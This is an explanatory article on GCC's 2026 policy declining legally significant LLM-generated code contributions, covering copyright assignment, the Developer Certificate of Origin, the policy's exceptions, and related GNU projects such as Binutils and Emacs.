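# GCC's 2026 ban on legally significant AI-generated code

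## What is GCC, and on what legal terms does it take code?

The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) is a set of free programs that translate the source code programmers write into instructions a computer can run. Several hundred people contribute to it each year, and anyone may offer a change. On 29 July 2026, GCC's steering committee, which sets project-wide rules, announced a policy on AI. For now, GCC declines any "legally significant" contribution (about 15 lines or more, under GNU guidelines) that contains or derives from the output of a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text and code. GCC's *AI Policy* gives no reasons for the rule. However, "legally significant" is a term from copyright, and the rule is hard to understand without knowing the terms on which GCC already accepted code from people.

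### What GCC does and who runs it

A processor can carry out only small steps, such as adding two numbers, copying a value or jumping to another instruction. People write programs in languages such as C and C++, where one line may stand for dozens of those steps, and a compiler such as GCC translates the program into them. In GCC, a front end first reads one language and checks the code against that language's rules. Optimisation passes then rewrite the program to run faster or use less memory without changing its results. Finally, a back end writes out instructions for one family of processors. GCC's front ends include C, C++, Objective-C, Fortran, Ada, Go, D and Modula-2. The initials first stood for "GNU C Compiler", according to the announcement of version 16.1 on 30 April (GCC, 2026), but their meaning changed as GCC added languages.

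A great deal of other software depends on GCC. *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*, a report from the news site It's FOSS, places it "at the heart of building software across GNU and Linux systems". A mistake in a compiler can harm more than its own users, because it can put wrong instructions into other people's programs, even those whose source code is correct.

GCC is also very large. Open Hub, a site that measures open-source projects, counted 16.8 million lines in September 2025 or somewhat earlier, of which 11.4 million were code and the rest comments and blank lines. That is about a third the length of the Linux kernel, which has 48 million lines by Open Hub's count. In the year to 8 November 2026, Open Hub counted 9,665 commits, or recorded changes, to GCC by 464 people. That was 19% more contributors than the year before, but only 1% more commits.

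Many GCC contributors write compilers for a living, although the release announcement thanks them as "this amazing group of volunteers". BayLibre, an engineering firm, reports that its team made 363 commits to GCC 16. That put it sixth among companies and institutions, behind Red Hat, Qualcomm (with Ventana Micro), AdaCore, SUSE and Arm. The ranking covers only commits from corporate or institutional email addresses, so it does not show what share of all commits came from companies. Employers come up often in GCC's legal paperwork because many contributors work on it for their jobs.

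A contributor proposes a change by sending a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. GCC asks contributors to email patches to a public mailing list with a description of the problem, test cases, a change log entry and a report of the tests they ran. For a change to the C or C++ front end, or to code that all the languages share, the contributor must bootstrap GCC (build the compiler using itself) and run every test suite. A maintainer, a developer with authority to accept changes to part of the project, then reviews the patch and approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. Some patches get no answer, and GCC advises contributors to send a reminder after about two weeks.

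Maintainers decide on patches, while the steering committee sets the project's policies and procedures. GCC says the committee also reviews nominations of new maintainers and accepts major additions such as a new front end. It acts only when someone raises an issue, and normally votes over two weeks. According to GCC, the committee was founded in 1998 to keep any one person, group or organisation from getting control of the project. Members serve as individuals and do not represent their employers.

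### How GCC stands to GNU and the Free Software Foundation

The G in GCC comes from the GNU Project, which Richard Stallman started in the 1980s to write a complete operating system that users would be free to run, study, change and share. GCC began as that system's compiler. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), a nonprofit, supports GNU and publishes its licences.

GCC's steering committee has close formal ties to the FSF and GNU but acts independently in practice. The FSF appointed it as GCC's official GNU maintainer in April 1999, and a new committee member needs the agreement of GNU's head, called the "Chief GNUisance", or of an assistant. Pfeifer (2021), in *Don't list RMS as member of the Steering Committee*, removed Stallman's name from the committee's web page, explaining that Stallman had been listed since 2012 because of his role in GNU and that his membership status had always been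 ambiguous. Two months later Edelsohn (2021), in *Update to GCC copyright assignment policy*, wrote on the committee's behalf that GCC "has grown to operate as an autonomous project".

GCC's committee made the AI policy, not GNU or the FSF, although GCC expects to revise it if the GNU Project's overall position changes.

### Copyright, copyleft and the GPLv3

Copyright gives the author of a work, including a program, the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. A licence is the owner's permission for other people to do some of those things, usually on conditions. People may read source code posted on a public website without a licence, but for the most part they may not reuse it.

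Many free software licences require little more than credit. Copyleft licences also require anyone who passes the program on, changed or not, to give the next person the same freedom to change and share it. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* defines copyleft as a general method for making a program free and requiring all modified and extended versions to be free too.

GCC's copyleft licence is version 3 of the GNU General Public License, or GPLv3. It allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the code, including commercially. Anyone who distributes it must supply the source code, keep the copyright notices, mark their changes and include the licence. A chip company may adapt GCC to its own processor and sell the result, but it must offer its customers the adapted source. If the company keeps the adapted version to itself, these conditions don't apply. The conditions are enforceable under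 copyright law because a company that ignores them has no permission to distribute the code.

The GPLv3 covers the compiler, but using GCC to compile a program does not put that program under the GPLv3. The manuals and some of the runtime libraries, which hold ready-made code that compiled programs call, have their own licence notices with different terms.

### Two ways to hand over code

All of that concerns outbound licensing, the terms on which users receive GCC. The AI policy concerns the inbound side, the code GCC accepts from contributors, and GCC has already changed its rules for contributions once.

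For decades GCC required contributors to assign their copyright to the FSF, except for small changes. Assignment made the FSF the owner of the copyright in place of the programmer. The legal scholar Eben Moglen explains in *Why the FSF Gets Copyright Assignments from Contributors* that the purpose was to help enforce the licence. The GNU Project argues that when a work has several authors, successful enforcement depends on all of them cooperating, whereas a single owner can act alone. The FSF also wanted a disclaimer from the programmer's employer where appropriate, since an employer may own the code its staff write, in which case the programmer has no copyright to assign.

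The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker (2021) wrote in *FSF Drops Assignment Requirement for GCC* that various contributors had refused to sign the FSF's agreement over the years, and that assignment, fairly common a couple of decades earlier, had become rare. GCC's steering committee ended the requirement, not the FSF as Meeker's title says. Edelsohn announced the change on 1 June 2021 and pointed out that the Linux kernel and many other major projects already worked without assignment. GCC would keep the GPLv3 and would from then on accept contributions with or without a transfer of copyright.

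Moglen (2021) published an independent legal analysis, *GCC Drops Requirement of Copyright Assignment to FSF*, the next day. He wrote that nothing had changed for users. Contributors could now keep their copyrights, which loosened GCC's ties to the FSF, and GCC's committee would have to start taking other copyright holders into account. But the FSF would "long remain the preponderant copyright holder" because it held the copyright to so much of the existing code.

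Contributors can now either assign copyright to the FSF or use the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that the Linux kernel project introduced and many other projects have since adopted. The FSF still prefers assignment for large contributions, and GCC directs people to forms that cover either one particular change or all their future changes. Small changes need neither assignment nor the DCO, and the AI policy's idea of a legally "insignificant" contribution corresponds to this old exemption.

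### What "Signed-off-by" certifies

To use the DCO, a contributor adds one line to the end of the patch's description: the words "Signed-off-by", a name and an email address. Developers with permission to commit code directly can instead put their names on a standing list that covers all their patches. The text that the line stands for, in GCC's *Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO) Sign-off*, has four clauses. The contributor accepts clause (d) in every case, along with whichever of the others fits:

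- (a) The contributor created the contribution, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the open-source licence that the file names.
- (b) The contribution builds on earlier work that, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, has an appropriate open-source licence, and that licence gives the contributor the right to submit the modified work.
- (c) Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) handed the contribution directly to the contributor, who has not modified it.
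- (d) The contributor understands that the contribution is public, and that the project will keep a record of it indefinitely, personal details included.

The name must be a "known identity". It can be an established online name rather than a legal one, as long as people in the community know the contributor by it and can contact them with later questions. Contributors who want to use an anonymous pseudonym, or who need an explicit disclaimer from an employer, should go through the FSF instead.

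Signing off puts a named person on record as having vouched for the code, but it transfers no copyright and proves nothing about the code. Such a record is useful if ownership is later disputed. Most projects collect none and accept code whenever the contributor seems to have intended to give it to them, according to *Copyright Assignment and Ownership* in Producing OSS, a guide to running open-source projects. This usually causes no trouble, but occasionally someone sues, claiming to own the code and never to have agreed to its release. The SCO Group, a software company, did something like this with Linux.

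A person who signs under clause (a) states without qualification that they have the right to submit the work, whereas clause (b) includes the qualifier "to the best of my knowledge". They can normally know they have that right for a function they typed themselves, but if an LLM wrote it, they would have to know whether anyone owns the output and whether it reproduces somebody else's code. Assigning copyright to the FSF doesn't solve this problem, since people can only assign a copyright that exists and belongs to them.

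### How developers now use LLMs

The first popular LLM coding tools worked like autocomplete on a phone. The programmer began a line, and the tool suggested the rest of it or the next few lines. Chatbots came next, and programmers could describe a problem and paste the answer into their files. The newer tools are agents, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A programmer gives an agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests, corrects its errors and returns a finished patch. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a description of this change as a shift from people writing code with an agent's help to agents writing code that people review.

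Coding agents have spread quickly. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, in which 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains sells coding tools, but it weighted the sample to avoid favouring its own customers. Estimates depend heavily on who is asked and when. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April poll whose respondents included students and academic researchers, 37% used agents daily at work, up from 14% on the same question in 2025. Developers also use AI for tasks other than writing code. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well, and 61% used it for debugging, which does not necessarily leave any generated text in the result.

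Developers who work mainly in C or C++, the languages that make up most of GCC, have been slower to adopt AI. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), they reported writing an average of 38% of their previous month's code without AI help, the highest share of any group. The average across all developers was about 27%, with another 47% or so written by agents. These figures are rough because developers estimated their own shares using broad answer brackets.

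Surveys about paid work may not apply to open-source projects, but researchers can examine those projects' public code history. Robbes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 projects on the hosting site GitHub and found traces of coding agents in between 22% and 29% of them by 21 February 2026. They also found that agents' contributions tended to be larger than people's, which matters for a rule that depends on length. In the projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) followed, the share of individual commits attributable to AI was lower, rising from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Both studies rely on marks that agents leave, such as an account name or a line in the commit message. A programmer who pastes in a chatbot's answer without mentioning it leaves no such mark, so the true shares are probably higher.

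In April 2026, GCC's steering committee approved a working group to draft an AI policy. The GNU Toolchain (GCC and its companion tools) had started to receive contributions made wholly or partly with LLMs, according to the group's page (GCC, 2026), and contributors wanted to know whether these were allowed.

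## What does the AI policy forbid and what does it allow?

The steering committee announced its AI policy about three months after it approved the working group. GCC's policy page is about 400 words long. It opens with a request that people treat one another kindly and presume good faith, because opinions on LLMs vary widely. Contributors who have not yet followed the rules should get guidance, and the page lists no penalties for them.

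### The main rule

For the time being, GCC declines legally significant contributions that "include LLM-generated content or are derived from LLM-generated content". The policy limits what goes into the compiler but does not ban developers from using AI. For example, a developer may ask a chatbot about GCC's optimiser and then write a patch without its help.

The policy also contains no line count. The figure of about 15 lines comes from GNU's guidelines for maintainers, as It's FOSS correctly reports, but some coverage attributes it to the policy. The headline of *GCC adopte une politique interdisant les contributions de code*, on the French site Developpez.com, describes a ban on contributions of "at least 15 lines". The GNU figure is approximate, and several small changes by one person can add up to a legally significant contribution, so a maintainer could refuse a 12-line generated patch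 from someone who had already sent a few others.

The policy is less clear about whether the whole contribution has to be legally significant, or only the generated part. Suppose a developer writes 100 lines by hand and an LLM supplies five more. Under the policy's literal wording, GCC declines the contribution because it is legally significant and includes LLM-generated content. It's FOSS reads the rule this way, writing that GCC won't take such a contribution if "any part of it traces back to an LLM". The Linux news site Linuxiac seems to read it more loosely. In a passage that Slashdot's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code* (2026) quotes, Linuxiac places the limit on "the inclusion of copyright-significant material", and five lines would normally fall short of that.

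The literal reading is closer to GCC's wording, but it would oddly let GCC accept the five generated lines as a separate patch while requiring it to refuse the same lines inside a larger patch that a person mostly wrote. Contributors can sometimes avoid this by splitting the patch, and GCC already asks them to send changes made for different reasons separately. Splitting does not work if the five lines sit in the middle of a function and do nothing by themselves.

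### Small changes

Maintainers are "free to accept" a legally insignificant change that an LLM generated, but they don't have to. The contributor must mark it clearly and meet the usual prerequisites for any patch. The code must follow GNU's coding standards, and it should come with a test or a reason why an adequate test is impossible. The contributor must also have tested exactly the change they are submitting, with no other changes in their copy of the source. A change to code that all the languages share needs a full build and test run, even if it is only eight lines long.

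Small changes need no DCO sign-off, so GCC can include a few generated lines whose origin nobody has certified, although the commit message will show that an LLM produced them.

### Test cases

Under the exception for test cases, maintainers may accept a legally significant test of any size, even if an LLM wrote all of it. A GCC test is usually a short program with notes on what the compiler should do with it, such as compile it without errors or warnings, reject it with a particular error, or produce a program that gives the right answer. The tests come with GCC's source code but are not part of the compiler that people run.

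GCC's page does not explain this exception for tests, but Siddhesh Poyarekar, a toolchain developer, had offered a justification in June, about six weeks before the announcement. *Nominations for Anthropic's Claude for Open Source program* (Myers, 2026) quotes the message, in which Poyarekar supported temporarily refusing LLM contributions. Others wanted an exception for tests, and Poyarekar thought it was "probably not that big a deal", because developers had routinely taken tests from Bugzilla, the bug tracker, "without much regard for copyright ownership questions". When GCC crashes on someone's program, that person may attach part of the program to a bug report, and a developer may then turn it into a permanent test. The code might belong to the person's employer or to someone else.

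By this argument, generated tests add little to a risk the project already takes. Poyarekar did not show that the risk is small, and gave a personal view, not the committee's.

An unsigned blog post, *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026), gives a different reason, that bad tests are much easier to remove later than bad code. The post cites nobody at GCC for this, but the point is reasonable. Other parts of a compiler come to depend on a function, whereas a developer can usually delete a test without breaking anything else. Easy removal would help with a copyright complaint as well as with a bug. Bad tests still do some harm, because contributors have to compare test results from before and after their change, and a test that expects the wrong behaviour can make a correct fix look like a mistake.

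Borisov's Linuxiac article, *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*, offers a third explanation. It says the policy treats tests separately from code that goes into GCC itself because tests are usually small programs for reproducing compiler bugs or checking behaviour. Their separation from the compiler may well matter, but their size can't be the reason, because the exception specifically covers tests long enough to be legally significant.

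GCC does not address patches that combine a fix with its test, although bug fixes normally take this form. Suppose an LLM wrote an eight-line fix and a 60-line test. If the maintainer counts both, the contribution is legally significant and does not qualify for the small-change allowance. Counting only the fix seems more sensible, since otherwise a contributor could lose that allowance by supplying the test that GCC asks for. It is also unclear whether "test cases" includes the scripts that run the tests.

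### Imported code

The policy does not apply to code that belongs primarily to another project and that GCC copies in out of convenience or need. GCC's example is libsanitizer, a library that helps detect memory errors and other faults in running programs and comes from LLVM, the other major free compiler project. According to It's FOSS, LLVM lets contributors use any AI tool if they disclose it, answer questions about their work and take full responsibility for the result.

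Long passages of AI-generated code can therefore enter GCC's source tree through LLVM. To prevent this, GCC's developers would have to investigate other projects' contributors or stop updating the libraries. The exemption is harder to apply when a GCC developer modifies the imported copy, because GCC does not explain how to decide where such a change "primarily" belongs.

### Disclosure and human responsibility

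Contributions of LLM-generated content must have an "Assisted-by:" tag in the commit message. Because GCC declines most long generated contributions, the tag will probably appear mainly on small changes and tests. A developer who used an LLM to understand a crash but wrote the fix alone has no generated content to disclose, so It's FOSS overstates the requirement when it applies the tag to "any AI-assisted contribution". GCC does not specify what should follow the colon, so one contributor might name a product and another the exact version of a model.

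Every contribution, including a hand-written one, must come from a person who understands the changes and is prepared to answer questions about them. A person must also decide whether to include the contribution in GCC. Only a person may provide the Signed-off-by line, and an LLM may not commit code to the repository.

These rules exclude some contributions short enough to pass the main rule. If someone has an agent find bugs, write three-line fixes and email them to the list unsupervised, the fixes are legally insignificant but still forbidden, because no person submitted them. Taken literally, the last rule also stops a maintainer from asking an agent to commit a patch the maintainer has already reviewed and approved.

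### Uses outside the policy

GCC exempts tools that enable people to work with their own devices, if the contributor verifies the output. Its examples are screen readers, text-to-speech, direct translations, and help with spelling or grammar. The working group had already suggested on its planning page that a simple early policy could make clear that LLM-based assistive technologies were allowed.

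The exemption would cover a blind programmer who uses an LLM to read the screen aloud. It probably also covers someone who can't type and dictates code word for word, since GCC's list only gives examples. It is unlikely to cover someone who describes a function aloud and has an LLM write it, because the function would still be LLM-generated code, even though that person may need the tool just as much.

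People may also use AI for research, analysis, debugging, finding and reporting bugs, and reviewing patches, as long as they do not include its output in the contribution. GCC also says they should not send AI output verbatim "without due consideration", and that AI should support human review, not replace it. The rules for bug reports are therefore much looser than those for code, since a contributor may submit a long LLM-written report after considering whether it is right.

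AI-assisted review can bring a patch under the ban. Suppose a reviewer asks an LLM for a better way to write a function and posts the 30-line answer, which the patch's author adopts. The patch then includes a legally significant amount of generated code, even though its author never used an LLM and may not know that the suggestion came from one.

### How the policy applies to particular patches

| Contribution | Result under the policy |
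|---|---|
| An 8-line fix that an LLM wrote | Maintainers may accept it, with an Assisted-by tag |
| A 40-line fix that an LLM wrote | GCC declines it |
| A 40-line patch that a person retyped from a generated draft | GCC declines it, as derived from LLM output |
| A 200-line test that an LLM wrote | Maintainers may accept it, with an Assisted-by tag |
| A hand-written fix for a bug that an LLM found | The ordinary rules apply, and it needs no tag |
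| A patch containing LLM autocompletions | Unclear |
| A code comment that an LLM translated | Probably acceptable if the contributor has checked it |

The retyped patch is a clear case because retyping doesn't change the code. Borisov writes that a contributor also can't clean up a substantial generated implementation by hand and present it as original work.

GCC doesn't define "derived from", so it is unclear how far the term extends. A developer might read a generated patch, close the window, and write different code that uses the same algorithm. Copyright protects the way a programmer expresses an idea, but not the idea or method itself, so the new code might not derive from the patch in the copyright sense, though it does in the everyday sense. The permission for research and analysis favours the narrower copyright meaning, since its only condition is that the output stay out of the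 contribution. But GCC doesn't specify any amount of rewriting that would make a generated patch the developer's own work.

The same uncertainty applies to bugs found by AI. If the LLM only reports that a function mishandles negative numbers, the fix is clearly the developer's own work. But debugging tools often propose a correction too, and a developer who has seen a 40-line correction may find it hard to write a fix that isn't influenced by it.

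While GCC was still discussing its policy, participants in an April thread questioned whether "LLM-generated code" should include autocompletion suggestions, according to GCC Newspaper's mailing list digest, *Policy on use of LLM tools and bug fixes* (2026). The final policy does not mention autocompletion. Traditional autocompletion looks up names that already exist in the program and involves no LLM, so its suggestions are not LLM-generated. But if a programmer accepts the next 20 lines suggested by an LLM, those lines are LLM-generated in any ordinary sense.

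Many completions fall between these two, supplying a word or half a line at a time. A long patch might contain dozens of them, and read literally, the main rule would disqualify the whole patch for any one. Few people who use such an editor could say afterwards which words they had typed themselves. If the ban applies only when the generated material is itself legally significant, a few short completions would be allowed, but someone would still have to decide when they added up to a legally significant amount. The policy refers only to large language models, whereas the working group's page distinguished these from small ones, which some editors use for completion.

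In June, replying to Poyarekar's support for a temporary refusal, Joseph Myers asked what would happen to non-native speakers who use LLMs to help translate their comments into English. The exemption for "direct translations" largely settles this. It applies a little less clearly to comments inside the source code, because it is for tools that help people work with their own devices, and a translated comment would become part of GCC. But the requirement to keep AI output out of contributions appears only in the paragraph on research and debugging, and translation is in a different paragraph. A checked translation is therefore probably allowed.

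The policy does not address code that GCC accepted before the announcement. GCC Newspaper reports that one contributor, Christopher Albert, sent the list a link to commits already in GCC's main line of development and noted that all of them had used some LLM assistance. This does not necessarily mean that the commits contain generated code, but if any do, the policy does not require anyone to label, rewrite or remove it.

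### The announcement and the replies

Coverage of the announcement does not report a full explanation from the committee. The Russian site Linux.org.ru, in *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями* (2026), reports that the committee warned the policy is not final and will change as the tools develop and the legal status of their output becomes clearer, which suggests that legal uncertainty played a part. The article infers from the policy's wording that GCC's developers worry mainly about where code comes from and whether GCC can lawfully distribute it.

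Developpez.com's headline instead groups GCC's decision with those of projects that object to poor-quality AI code. Accounts can differ this much because the policy page gives no reasons. The working group had called the justification "as important as the policy itself" and had planned a detailed assessment with external references, but that part of its page is only marked "TODO". The page's last status entry is dated 27 April.

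David Edelsohn's announcement on the GCC mailing list drew 13 replies from seven people by the end of July, according to GCC's *July 2026 Archives by date* (2026). Richard Biener wrote four of them. Jonathan Wakely, Sam James and Arthur Cohen, all members of the working group that helped prepare the policy, wrote six between them. Myers, Andrew Teylu and Claudio Bantaloukas wrote one each.

GCC expects the policy to evolve with its community and will review it by the start of 2027. The policy has no expiry date, so the restrictions will continue unless GCC changes them.

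## How did GCC and the GNU Project arrive at this rule?

In December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated patch in a GCC bug report, and GCC had no policy for handling it. The steering committee announced one about seven months later. In between, two developers drafted a stricter ban, a working group revised the approach, and maintainers of other GNU packages either made their own rules or waited for one covering all of GNU.

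The FSF's Licensing and Compliance Lab had already begun to examine what LLMs mean for free software licences, and Krzysztof Siewicz spoke on the subject at the 2025 GNU Tools Cauldron, a conference for people who work on GCC and related tools. According to birdculture's summary, *FSF Examines Licensing Implications of Large Language Models for Free Software*, one concern was whether generated code counts as a derivative of the code in a model's training data, and what that would mean for complying with the GPL.

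### The first draft

On 14 March 2026, a contributor named Jerry D asked on the GCC mailing list (2026) whether GCC had a specific policy. He or she wrote that LLM services seemed to be getting very good at producing bug fixes, although they sometimes added unrelated lines. Jeff Law replied the same day that the steering committee was trying to work out a good policy.

A month later, on 16 April, Richard Earnshaw pointed out that the Linux kernel had recently adopted rules for AI coding assistants, and asked whether GCC had made any progress. Jonathan Wakely answered that he and Carlos O'Donell had prepared a draft. He believed the steering committee was looking into the matter, and said the FSF was working on policies too.

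Wakely described the draft as similar to the kernel's position in some ways. An LLM could not sign the DCO, and a contributor who had used one should disclose it with an Assisted-by tag instead of listing the LLM as a co-author. But the draft did not allow AI-generated code, although contributors could use AI for assistance, ideas and testing.

Wakely gave only legal reasons. He said that the status of AI-generated code is unclear, that nobody can copyright it, and that it does not meet the legal prerequisites for contributions to GCC. The first two are a little hard to reconcile, because if the law is unclear, someone may turn out to own the code. They fit together better if the uncertainty is about something else, such as whether the code copies another person's work. Wakely did not address this in his message, which was a short reply to a question, not a full defence of the draft.

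Christopher Albert, who had used AI tools to develop many recent fixes, objected that such a strict rule could make GCC lose a way of working that had gone well. Others in the discussion disliked LLMs for reasons unrelated to law or code, and GCC Newspaper mentions ecological and geopolitical objections. The July policy does not refer to any of these.

### The working group

The working group's page dates from 16 April, the same day as Earnshaw's question. The steering committee approved the group on 24 April and appointed Wakely to lead it and find volunteers. The first three were O'Donell, Sudakshina Das and Jason Merrill. O'Donell joined in what GCC calls a "cross-project capacity", because he wanted GCC and its companion tools to have matching policies. The group later grew to eight members with Joel Sherrill, Sam James, Robin Dapp and Arthur Cohen, according to *Проект GCC отказался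 принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями*.

Two of the first four members had already drafted a ban, which made a ban more likely. But the group's final policy is more permissive than that draft in several ways.

The group's main task was to recommend a preliminary policy to the steering committee. It also aimed to write a detailed assessment with external references, and allowed no more than three months for the initial version. It had to decide, too, whether GCC should publish a simple policy immediately and leave a more detailed one to another working group.

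heise online's *AI Slop or better code* linked the group's launch to complaints from many open-source projects about "AI slop", poor-quality generated code that takes up maintainers' time. It also reported that the Linux Foundation had raised $12.5 million in March from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies to help maintainers cope with the growing volume of AI-generated code. The group's own page describes contributors who want to know what they may submit, and does not mention slop. It also lists other projects that had already published preliminary policies, including the kernel and the emulator QEMU.

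At a meeting in May, the members discussed how they would work and aimed to send their recommendations to the steering committee by the end of June, according to GCC Newspaper's *AI Policy Working Group Met* (2026). Wakely was to post summaries to the mailing list. The group also discussed a recent email from Richard Stallman about AI policies for GNU projects. GCC Newspaper does not report what he recommended, so it is hard to tell whether the email influenced GCC's policy.

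### The Binutils precedent

GCC's developers had a model for the rule in a related project, GNU Binutils. Binutils is a package of tools that includes an assembler and a linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Many people who build software with GCC also use Binutils, and some developers work on both.

Binutils does not currently accept LLM-generated patches because, it says, the copyright status of generated code is unclear. GCC gives no reason for its rule. Binutils does accept generated changes that are not legally significant, such as spelling corrections and small formatting cleanups. Contributors may also use an LLM to search for published information, for text-to-speech, and perhaps for inspiration, as long as its output does not end up in the patch.

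According to Binutils, a person must take part in every submission because each contribution needs either a DCO sign-off or an FSF copyright assignment, and only a person, not a bot, can provide either one. These documents assure the project that the submitter has the legal right to contribute the code and that Binutils can use it under the GPL.

Binutils has since loosened its labeling rule. The original policy, in GNU Binutils' *Add a position statement about LLM generated content*, required contributors to label small generated changes with a "Generated-By:" line naming the LLM. The current version only encourages this. In both versions, the label is meant to get contributors into the habit of marking generated changes in case Binutils later accepts larger ones.

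A proposal on the mailing list for elfutils, a set of tools that read and process compiled programs, also used the Binutils policy as a model, along with QEMU's. It would bar generated content but let contributors use LLMs to research, analyse or debug a contribution. GCC's policy permits these uses in very similar terms, but the similarity does not establish which text it was based on. Drafts on the mailing list for Guix, GNU's package manager, also use GNU's "legally significant" test.

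### The stop-gap proposal in June

In mid-June, when the working group had still not produced a first draft, a discussion began about nominating people for Claude for Open Source, Anthropic's programme that gives open-source developers free access to its models. The discussion reached the mailing list of GDB, the GNU debugger, and soon turned to what GCC and its companion projects should do about LLM contributions in the meantime.

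On 15 June, O'Donell offered to put a temporary rule in place until the group had a draft. His suggested wording, quoted in a reply by Myers, was "no LLM contributions accepted". Siddhesh Poyarekar supported this the next day but preferred something closer to the Binutils policy, and did not object to an exception for tests. GCC's policy, announced six weeks later, looks more like Poyarekar's version than O'Donell's because it leaves room for small changes and tests. Reports on the July announcement do not mention an earlier interim ban.

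The discussion also raised the question of whether O'Donell should stay in the working group. In reply to a message from Mark Wielaard, O'Donell promised to ask Wakely and the other members whether they believed he could be impartial. Five days later, O'Donell (2026) reported that the group had considered this first and decided that he could continue. He did not give its reasons. The concern is understandable, because the programme under discussion was a benefit from a company, and the group was deciding whether to accept output from that company's models. However, O'Donell had co-written a ban on generated code before April and had just proposed another, so his record shows little sign of bias towards AI companies.

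### From the draft to the policy

The steering committee adopted the working group's recommended policy, according to Krčmář's *GCC oznamuje strategii v oblasti umělé inteligence*. David Edelsohn announced it on 29 July, about four weeks after the group had hoped to submit its recommendations, and promised regular reviews.

The table compares the Binutils policy and the April draft, as Wakely described it, with what GCC finally adopted.

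| | GNU Binutils | April draft | GCC's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long generated code | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Legally insignificant changes | Accepts | Wakely mentioned no exception | Maintainers may accept |
| Generated tests | Same rule as for other code | Allowed AI for "testing", perhaps not for writing tests | Maintainers may accept at any length |
| Label | "Generated-By:", optional | "Assisted-by:" | "Assisted-by:", compulsory |
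| Reason | Unclear copyright status | Unclear legal status, no copyright, legal prerequisites not met | None |

The biggest change is the exception for tests. If generated code does not meet the legal prerequisites for contributions, as Wakely argued in April, then a 200-line generated test doesn't meet them either. The working group may have decided that the legal risk was smaller for tests, as Poyarekar thought, or that tests were useful enough to outweigh the risk. It may also have changed its mind about the law. Wakely's message may therefore not give the official reason for the final policy, though it is the fullest explanation anyone in the group is known to have given before the announcement.

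GCC is stricter than Binutils in one respect. The Binutils policy applies to patches that contain LLM output, while GCC also declines contributions "derived from" such output. If a developer started from a generated draft and rewrote all of it, Binutils might accept the result, but GCC's decision would depend on how its maintainers understand "derived".

### The missing assessment

The working group planned an assessment that would have settled much of this, but GCC does not appear to have published it. The policy page has no assessment or references. Of the 184 messages on GCC's mailing list in July, the only ones with AI in the subject line are GCC's announcement and the replies to it. The group might have explained its reasoning somewhere less prominent.

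One possible reason is that GCC chose the simple initial policy that the group had been asked to consider. The text is short, applies "for the time being" and has an early review date, all of which would suit a temporary rule. Under the group's original plan, another working group would then write the detailed version. There is no sign yet that GCC has set up that second group.

The lack of an assessment will also make the coming review harder, because the committee's members will first have to agree on what the ban was for. If the committee had written that it was waiting for, say, a court decision or tools that could detect copied code, they could now check whether that had happened.

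### Waiting for GNU

GNU packages have responded differently to the lack of a common rule. Binutils and GCC each wrote their own. In March 2026, the maintainers of Emacs, GNU's text editor, decided to wait and to refuse LLM-generated code in the meantime "as a precaution". They argued that the GNU Project should make the decision, since it would apply to every GNU package. Human Emacs (2026), a statement by users and developers who oppose LLM-generated contributions, quotes the maintainers' explanation.

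The Emacs rule has led to at least one rejection. andros.dev's *Human fear in Emacs* describes a 92-line performance patch that the Emacs developers rejected after its author disclosed that an LLM had drafted it. The author had reviewed, modified and tested the code and accepted legal responsibility for it. The blog's writer thinks the decision punished honesty, because nobody would have known if the author had kept quiet.

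The people behind Human Emacs worry instead that GNU will be too lenient. They write that the Emacs maintainers' doubts have been almost entirely about copyright, and that a clever legal argument could remove those doubts without addressing the harm they believe LLMs do to communities. If GNU Emacs accepts generated code, they intend to maintain a separate version without it. They also dispute that Emacs has to wait for GNU's decision, because a package can add stricter rules of its own.

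Stallman's general opinion of LLMs is better known than his email to GNU projects. In *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*, conducted by Hall, he called them "pretend intelligence" and argued that they do not understand the text they produce. He also objected to how people use them, because most well-known LLMs run only on a company's servers, so users cannot change the program or even obtain a copy. He rejects doing one's own computing on such a service, even if the server's software is free. But he had heard of one LLM that seemed to come with full freedom, including its training data, and said he would call it free if that proved true.

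These objections concern the LLM user's freedom, whereas the Binutils and GCC rules concern the submitted code. A GNU policy that followed Stallman's reasoning might therefore depend on which model a contributor used and whether it ran on the contributor's own computer. GCC and Binutils do not make that distinction, and the Emacs developers evidently didn't make it for the 92-line patch, which came from an open-weights model that anyone can download and run. Such a model would not necessarily satisfy Stallman, who also looks for free release of the training data. Applying his views to GNU policy is guesswork, because he did not discuss contributions to GNU packages in the interview.

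As of early December 2026, GNU does not appear to have published an AI policy for all its packages. In late October, the Human Emacs statement still described one as forthcoming. FSF's *Free Software Supporter* (2026), a monthly newsletter, lists no such policy among the headlines of its 1 December issue, although it covers GNU news as specific as a new version of Automake, a tool for building software. The newsletter may have omitted it, but that would be odd for a rule covering every GNU package.

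GCC expects its policy to change "as the overall GNU Project position is updated", but it has not promised to adopt whatever GNU decides. If GNU allowed generated code, GCC could probably keep its stricter rule, by the same reasoning that Human Emacs applies to Emacs. But if GNU banned all generated code, including tests, the steering committee would have to give up its exception for tests or openly depart from GNU, as it did in 2021 when it stopped requiring copyright assignment.

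GCC does not appear to have amended its policy since July. The steering committee is due to review it by the start of 2027, so the committee may have to decide whether to keep the ban before GNU has a position for it to follow.

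## Where does the 15-line threshold come from?

The figure of about 15 lines comes from a rule in *Information for Maintainers of GNU Software*, a handbook for people who run GNU packages. When the FSF owned a package's copyright, its maintainers had to get signed papers from contributors, and the rule helped them decide which changes were too small to need them.
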